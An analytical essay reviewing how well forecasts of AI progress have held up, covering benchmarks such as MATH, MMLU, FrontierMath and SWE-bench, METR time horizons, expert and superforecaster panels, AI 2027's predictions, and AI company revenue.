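The permitted range of answers could also explain some of the gap. Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability evenly between 60% and 80%, and the result falls in that range. If the question allows answers from 0% to 100%, her forecast is five times as concentrated as one spread evenly over all permitted answers, and she scores ln 5, or 1.6. If it allows only 50% to 90%, the same forecast scores ln 2, or 0.7. A difference in average scores between two sets of questions is therefore weak evidence of a difference in skill. This also applies to comparisons with an earlier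 Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, in which top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions.

Prieto compared questions that settled within a year of closing with those that took about two years, and found no loss of accuracy on the longer ones. But he had so few questions that he could have missed a substantial effect. His 95% interval for the change in score per unit of time is −0.002 to 0.002. If the unit is a day, the interval is consistent with a loss of 0.73 points a year, which is more than the crowd's average score.

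The crowd was also overconfident when it overestimated progress. More than half of the results that fell below its median forecast also fell below its 10th percentile, compared with the fifth that good calibration would produce.

### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a site where people earn money for accurate predictions. As he explains in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics contests, and another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The third tests whether a model can recognise actions in videos, and the fourth tests whether it can still recognise pictures altered to fool it.

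| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (altered pictures) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals. The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected the odds of a model solving a problem to double in the first year, but those odds rose almost 14-fold. They hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast.

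Luck partly explains why the MATH forecast was so far off. The 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, whose developers published the result on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were simply bad at the task. The prizes were small, about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, about $2,500 to forecast the record score on MATH in 2026. Samotsvety used software without that limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Lifland, who took part in the Hypermind contest, thought there was a 40% chance that his interval for MMLU would have included the result if the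 site had let him widen it. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt also suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters. He based this on his own low expectations and on conversations, because hardly any researchers had written down predictions.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The record on MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the record on MMLU was at his 66th percentile. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he rated the Metaculus crowd slightly better than himself and Hypermind the worst of the groups he compared. In July 2022 Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, far outside Hypermind's distribution.

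Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether his forecasts had succeeded for the reasons he gave. On MATH, he had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Because his reasoning was mostly right, his success is more convincing than two good percentiles alone would be, though he still forecast only two questions.

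### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated their forecasts from June to October 2022, included questions on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
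|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Across the benchmarks and the mathematical olympiad, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, though experts did less so on QuALITY, where they gave the actual result a 43.5% probability.

The experts did better on all four AI outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which is the product of the ratios between the two groups' probabilities. But all four depended on the same improvements in language models, and if they amount to a single test, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

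Some of the experts' advantage may have come from following the news. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the Minerva result, perhaps because they ran short of time, while the experts may have known about it. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second round, but not by enough.

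Over all 38 settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The questions on climate technology help to explain why the experts' lead on AI disappeared:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
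| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in a year | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field and those in AI happened to be right. Four related AI outcomes are not enough evidence to tell which explanation is correct.

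Individual participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat the no-change forecast or simple trend extrapolation. The median forecast did about one standard deviation better than individual participants, which would put it at roughly the 84th percentile of participants. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change forecast.

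### Why the benchmark forecasts were too low

Forecasters may have paid too little attention to how quickly scores had risen on earlier language tests. In a comment on Steinhardt's first review, Owain Evans pointed to LAMBADA, a language benchmark where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Scores on MATH rose in almost the same way. Lifland agreed that he had given too little weight to such cases, and added that models beat the human score on another test, SuperGLUE, in about a year and a half. He had also underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 drew them to language models.

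These examples are persuasive, but people chose them after seeing the MATH result. Lifland knew of no thorough study of how scores usually rise after a benchmark's release. Such a study would need to include benchmarks on which progress was slow, because those are easier to forget.

A forecaster who extrapolated from earlier scores on the MATH benchmark would not have predicted Minerva's result. According to a 2023 post by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the benchmark's creators observed in 2021 that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and concluded that on this trend substantial progress would take better algorithms as well as larger models. Minerva's developers then trained a language model further on a large amount of mathematical text, which raised the record by more than 40 points at once.

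The success of trend extrapolation in the persuasion tournament doesn't contradict this. That result covers all 38 questions, so it isn't evidence that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores.

A sudden change in training methods is therefore a good explanation for the MATH miss of June 2022, but not for the later misses. By the end of the persuasion tournament, Minerva's result had been public for months, and one participant had cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had made reasonable forecasts for 2023 with the same public information, so a well-informed forecaster could have expected faster progress than the superforecasters did.

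However, forecasters on the MMLU question were partly trying to guess a result that a company already had. In a comment on Steinhardt's second review, a participant in both the Hypermind contest and the persuasion tournament said he had stayed out of that question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

The three exercises also overlap too much to count as three independent pieces of evidence that people underestimate AI. Steinhardt's contest and the persuasion tournament both used MATH and MMLU, and the same few language models produced much of the progress on both benchmarks. Prieto's finding about benchmarks is more independent because his questions covered a wider range of tests, including image recognition.

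Other results from the period show no general tendency to underestimate progress. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated progress. He found no bias in the 2019–2020 series. In Steinhardt's contest, scores on the altered images rose more slowly than forecasters expected.

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that the errors were largest for language. Cotra and Piper report that respondents in 2016 expected faster progress in games and robotics than occurred, and slower progress in language. Researchers surveyed in mid-2022 expected AI to take years to be able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months.

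Forecasters underestimated how well language models would score on tests of knowledge and reasoning, especially from 2022 onwards, but the evidence does not show that they underestimate AI in general. Because agents are built from language models, these errors are a reason to allow for sudden jumps when forecasting agent benchmarks. They do not justify raising every forecast by a fixed amount, since forecasters who have learned from them may no longer predict too low.

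### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

Participants' accuracy on the persuasion tournament's resolved questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of existential risk by 2100. The organisers had hoped this accuracy would show whose views on existential risk to trust.

A link could still exist, because the 38 questions may have been too varied to show it. They covered subjects as different as bioweapons and renewable energy, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judging the danger from advanced AI.

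The next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Both groups' forecasts for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030 were between about $100 million and $180 million, while Cotra and Piper expected a run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader of their post noticed that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussions, so the debate made the experts' forecast worse if Cotra and Piper were right.

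## How forecasts made since late 2024 turned out

People who forecast language-model scores in 2021 and 2022 mostly expected too little progress. Forecasters who started in late 2024 could learn from those errors, and by then they had agent benchmarks to forecast. Their forecasts of scores a year ahead were much more accurate, and some were too high while others were too low.

### The 2025 survey

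AI Digest collected answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them reported professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years' experience or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put that milestone at 2047. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The survey is therefore evidence about people who expect fast progress, but weak evidence about researchers or professional forecasters in general.

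| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Share of the rise foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

The last column shows the median respondent's expected rise divided by the actual rise, both measured from the lower starting score. A forecast of no change would have been much less accurate on all five benchmarks.

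The accuracy of the FrontierMath median in the table overstates how well respondents forecast. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. The combined median was almost exactly right because it fell between the two.

The first group had no trend to extend, since no model had scored above 2%. The second group gave one jump too much weight, and Epoch AI's reviewer admits to the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50% by December. He thought even 75% was reasonable because about three quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below, but it turned out that a problem's level did not reliably predict whether AI systems could solve it.

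The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Many respondents doubted that laboratories would publish high scores. They also argued that the tasks were hard, but didn't look at how fast scores had been rising. An agent can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, but few people knew this at the time, and those with low forecasts thought the tasks required visual skills that language models lacked.

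On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, scores were lower than forecast. Respondents expected the benchmark to be nearly saturated, and the statistical forecast by Pimpale and colleagues was too high by almost the same amount. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks held scores down, because separate analyses estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. But OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the suite, which makes faulty tasks a more plausible explanation than Epoch AI allows.

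Even some of the best forecasters overestimated benchmark scores. Ajeya Cotra finished third out of the 421 forecasters with predictions she registered on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement. In her own review, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She notes that this reverses the usual view that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate practical use.

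#### Intervals, autonomy and timelines

Respondents could also give 80% credible intervals. The share of intervals that contained the result was 87% for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average is 81%, about the 80% expected with good calibration, but with only five related outcomes from one year, this could easily be luck. Fewer than four in ten respondents gave usable intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. For AI companies' revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the result.

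One question was directly about autonomy. Forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown, from low to medium. The median forecast was 65%, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached medium within months. The forecast was reasonable, with a Brier penalty of 0.12. But the outcome depended on how OpenAI interpreted its own thresholds, so it is weaker evidence about agents than the benchmark results are.

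Respondents also put the chance of a higher cybersecurity rating at 60%, and OpenAI's Deep Research soon received one. They put the chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at only 30%. Many had doubted that models could give useful help to people without expert training. Epoch AI settled the question about this rating as "yes" after OpenAI had changed its categories.

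People with short timelines gave higher benchmark forecasts, at least on FrontierMath, but they were no more accurate. On the five benchmarks, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected it later. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time. A year of benchmark results therefore provided almost no evidence for favoring one group's timelines over the other's.

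### Time horizons for the end of 2026

In late 2025, when the longest published time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, METR staff answered an informal poll about what the record would be at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% probability that it would exceed 16 hours (12 respondents) and a 29% probability that it would exceed 32 hours (10 respondents). A smooth curve fitted to these two averages has a median of about 22 hours. A doubling time of seven months would have brought the record to about 10 hours, so the staff were either relying on the faster recent trend or expecting that trend to steepen.

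On 14 January 2026, after a new model had raised the record to about five hours, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. Both Cotra's forecast and the staff forecast look good. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale puts 27 hours at about the 58th percentile of Cotra's forecast and the 62nd of the staff's.

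The comparison is imperfect because the 27-hour estimate comes from new, harder tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, most of the new estimates stayed within the old confidence intervals, but GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%. If the November tasks changed horizons by as much in either direction, 27 hours would correspond to between about 17 and 42 hours on the earlier suite, or about the 28th to the 82nd percentile of Cotra's forecast. The forecast holds up reasonably well across that range, but nobody can tell whether it was slightly low or slightly high.

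Agents may have shorter time horizons on METR's new tasks than on its old ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in late 2025. At METR's own growth rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, that would have risen to about 54 hours in a year, twice the reported 27 hours. Either growth after that model was slower than the overall trend, or an agent with a 27-hour horizon on the new tasks would have had a longer one on the old tasks. METR's staff had foreseen a difficulty of this kind and put the chance of getting a comparable figure at only about 60%.

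The year also has a few weeks left. If the record time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 35 hours on 31 December, so a single new model could exceed the 32 hours that METR's staff thought unlikely.

#### A revision that went too far

Cotra abandoned her January forecast after seven weeks. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon had been estimated at 12 hours, and agents had completed some very large, precisely specified projects. In March she wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. She now guessed that their horizon would be over 100 hours on the kind of software tasks in METR's suite, if it could be measured.

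Going from 27 hours to 100 takes 1.9 doublings, or about seven months at the current rate, so the record would reach 100 hours in June 2027. Even if the old tasks would have given 54 hours, reaching 100 would take about three more months. So the January forecast was probably closer than the revision. Cotra knew the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very noisy and said she didn't take the number literally. But the estimate and the large projects together moved her forecast by a factor of more than four, much as o3 had moved the FrontierMath forecasts too far.

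She was right to think METR might struggle to build tasks that could measure agents through the end of the year. Two months later, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Her guess was about tasks similar to the old ones, so METR's November figures are evidence against it but not conclusive.

Some other forecasts of the trend's speed were also wrong. ryan_greenblatt had thought an eight-hour time horizon possible by August 2025, but no model reached it until Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold a year, so growth would now have to slow in 2027 for that prediction to hold.

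### What the expert panel expected

When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its LEAP survey on 20 April 2026, the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. All three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours, with the experts at 3.4.

The old seven-month trend gives almost the same answer. There were 8.4 months left in the year, and

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours.

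At 3.6 months per doubling, the result would be 7.6 hours. The panel's medians therefore matched a growth rate that METR's January data had already shown to be out of date. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The record had risen most of the way to the panel's year-end medians in under three weeks, although the model took longer than that to develop.

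The panel's longer forecasts look much too slow. Going from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours to one of eight hours takes log₂(8/1.5), or 2.4, doublings. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, that would take about 17 months, until September 2027. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030, so both groups expected growth to become slower than even the old rate.

At the faster rate, doubling every 3.6 months from Mythos's 3.1 hours in May, the record 80% horizon would have passed eight hours in early October 2026. METR's November figure of 27 hours doesn't show that this happened, because it is for a 50% success rate. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and for Opus 4.6 the ratio was about 10. At those ratios, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of between two and a half and five hours. The ratio would have to be below 3.4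 for the 80% horizon to reach eight hours.

Naam gives a much higher figure, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That figure can't apply to METR's new tasks, because it is almost the same as the record 50% horizon from almost three months later, and an agent's 80% horizon has to be shorter than its 50% horizon. Agents have therefore probably not reached eight hours on the new tasks. They need between 0.7 and 1.6 more doublings, which would come during 2027 even on the seven-month trend. The experts' median of 2030 would be right only if progress slowed very sharply.

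### How *AI 2027* has fared

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains enough dates and numbers to grade in detail. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

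| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that computing power was mostly on schedule but the speed-up of software research was behind schedule. They judged most of the scenario's descriptions accurate, including that of computer-using assistants that impress people but struggle to find regular users.

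The headline figure of 65% depends on how the forecasters combined the results. They averaged within each category and then across categories, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their choice is reasonable and makes their own scenario look worse, which is somewhat reassuring given that they graded their own predictions.

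For time horizons, the result depends on which version of the forecast one checks. The 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in early 2027. But the graph readers originally saw contained an error that made its curve steeper, and the horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. The corrected curve is the better test of the model.

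Outsiders had noticed the gaps months earlier. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous record-holders. A reader replied that a line on the *AI 2027* graph reached four hours by the end of 2025, which would take a model with about eight times GPT-5's horizon. The reader correctly doubted that such a model would appear, as the record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

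Another commenter, Aaron Staley, pointed out that scores on SWE-bench Verified were also well below the scenario's path. He put the record at about 64% when *AI 2027* came out, while Lifland and Kokotajlo measured from 72%, close to the 71.7% that o3 had scored with five attempts per task. A pace of progress calculated from a single benchmark can depend heavily on the starting score. The rise to 74.5% was only about a fifth of the predicted gain when measured from 72%, but half of it when measured from 64%.

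In the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* gave a more favourable review, putting events about one month behind the scenario. A one-month lag after roughly six months is a pace of about 83%, close to the 84% that Lifland and Kokotajlo got by taking the median of their individual predictions. Much of the apparent disagreement between "a month behind" and "65%" arises because the reviewers counted different things.

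#### Behind on one measure, ahead on another

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. By November they and their colleagues had concluded that the speedup in AI progress due to AI itself was five months ahead of the scenario, and they moved their dates for automated research into 2027.

Time horizons, however, appear to be well behind the forecast. In a typical run of the April 2025 model with *AI 2027*'s timing, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If a 27-hour agent has an 80% horizon of five hours at most, the measured record is 24 times too short, and closing that gap would take about 16 months even at the current rate of growth. A conversion error between METR's suites might account for a factor of two, but hardly for the whole gap.

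The speed-up arrived earlier than forecast, but the long time horizons that were supposed to come before it did not. Researchers may be able to gain a lot from agents with fairly short horizons by dividing projects into pieces and checking the results. If so, Lifland and Jurkovic set the required horizon too high in 2025. Alternatively, METR's estimate of the speed-up may be too high.

Naam criticizes the scenario more harshly. He calculates that its projected 80% horizon is now 111 times what OpenAI measures on its own internal work and 114 times what Google measures. The forecast was about METR's tidier tasks, so these ratios don't test its accuracy, but they do show how misleading it would be to read the forecast as a prediction about ordinary research work.

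### Who expected too little

The widest recent comparison of forecasters is by Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In October he compared 18 months of progress with what several groups had predicted:

| Group | Todd's finding |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters and the public | Underestimated progress the most |
| AI experts | Better, but still too slow |
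| Todd himself | Better than most, but too slow |
| Leaders of AI companies | Slightly too optimistic |

Todd made his own predictions in a March 2025 article that argued for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He correctly expected the four main sources of progress he named to keep working: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and better scaffolds. But his numbers were too low. He predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. The AI Digest respondents had already forecast 40% by the end of 2025, so a better forecast was available when he wrote.

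His verdict on company leaders is generous. He suggests that a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. But 18 months is three times as long as promised, and a forecaster who missed a time horizon by that factor would not get much credit. Leaders also make many loosely worded predictions, so the result depends on which ones a reviewer picks and how he reads them.

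Scoring the forecasts in October biases the results towards finding that people underestimated progress, because many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026. A forecast that has already been exceeded is certainly too low, but one that looks too high could still come true by December. A count of errors in October therefore leaves out some of the forecasts that will prove too high. Lehmann found a similar problem with questions that settle early.

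The ranking of the groups doesn't hold on every question either. On METR's time horizons, the superforecasters in the LEAP panel gave slightly higher medians for 2026 than the experts did, and their forecasts reached eight hours two years sooner. The superforecasters have also changed their minds more, so a finding that they lag behind experts may soon be out of date. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which about halved the gap between them.

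The people who expected the fastest progress are also exceptions to the claim that "almost everyone" underestimated it. The AI Digest respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred through 2025. Groups that started with slow expectations often underestimated progress, and the underestimation grew in 2026 as progress sped up.

### Why revenue was harder than scores

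The median AI Digest respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many of the respondents who explained their reasoning had extrapolated from past growth of two to three times a year, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold from the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion.

Percentages can make large errors on benchmarks look smaller than this miss, which was by a factor of 1.9. On Cybench, the median forecast of 62% implies odds of 1.6 to 1 on solving a task, while the actual 82% implies odds of 4.6 to 1, a difference of a factor of 2.8. The forecast intervals allow a fairer comparison because they don't depend on units, and they covered the actual result less often on revenue (58%) than on Cybench (70%).

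The error on revenue has also lasted longer. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* came closer, forecasting that the leading company would reach $55 billion in 2026. Since the two companies together had passed $100 billion by July, the larger must have had at least $50 billion.

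Respondents may have done worse on revenue partly because, as Epoch AI suggests, good data was scarcer. Few companies publish regular figures. But a longer record wouldn't have been enough, because growth was speeding up. The LEAP panel had six years of time horizons and still gave medians that fit the earlier, slower rate. In both cases, forecasters would have done better by giving substantial weight to the possibility that the most recent growth rate would last or rise.

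Although spending on AI grew fast, the public worried about it less than respondents expected. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Some had predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to catch the public's attention within the year.
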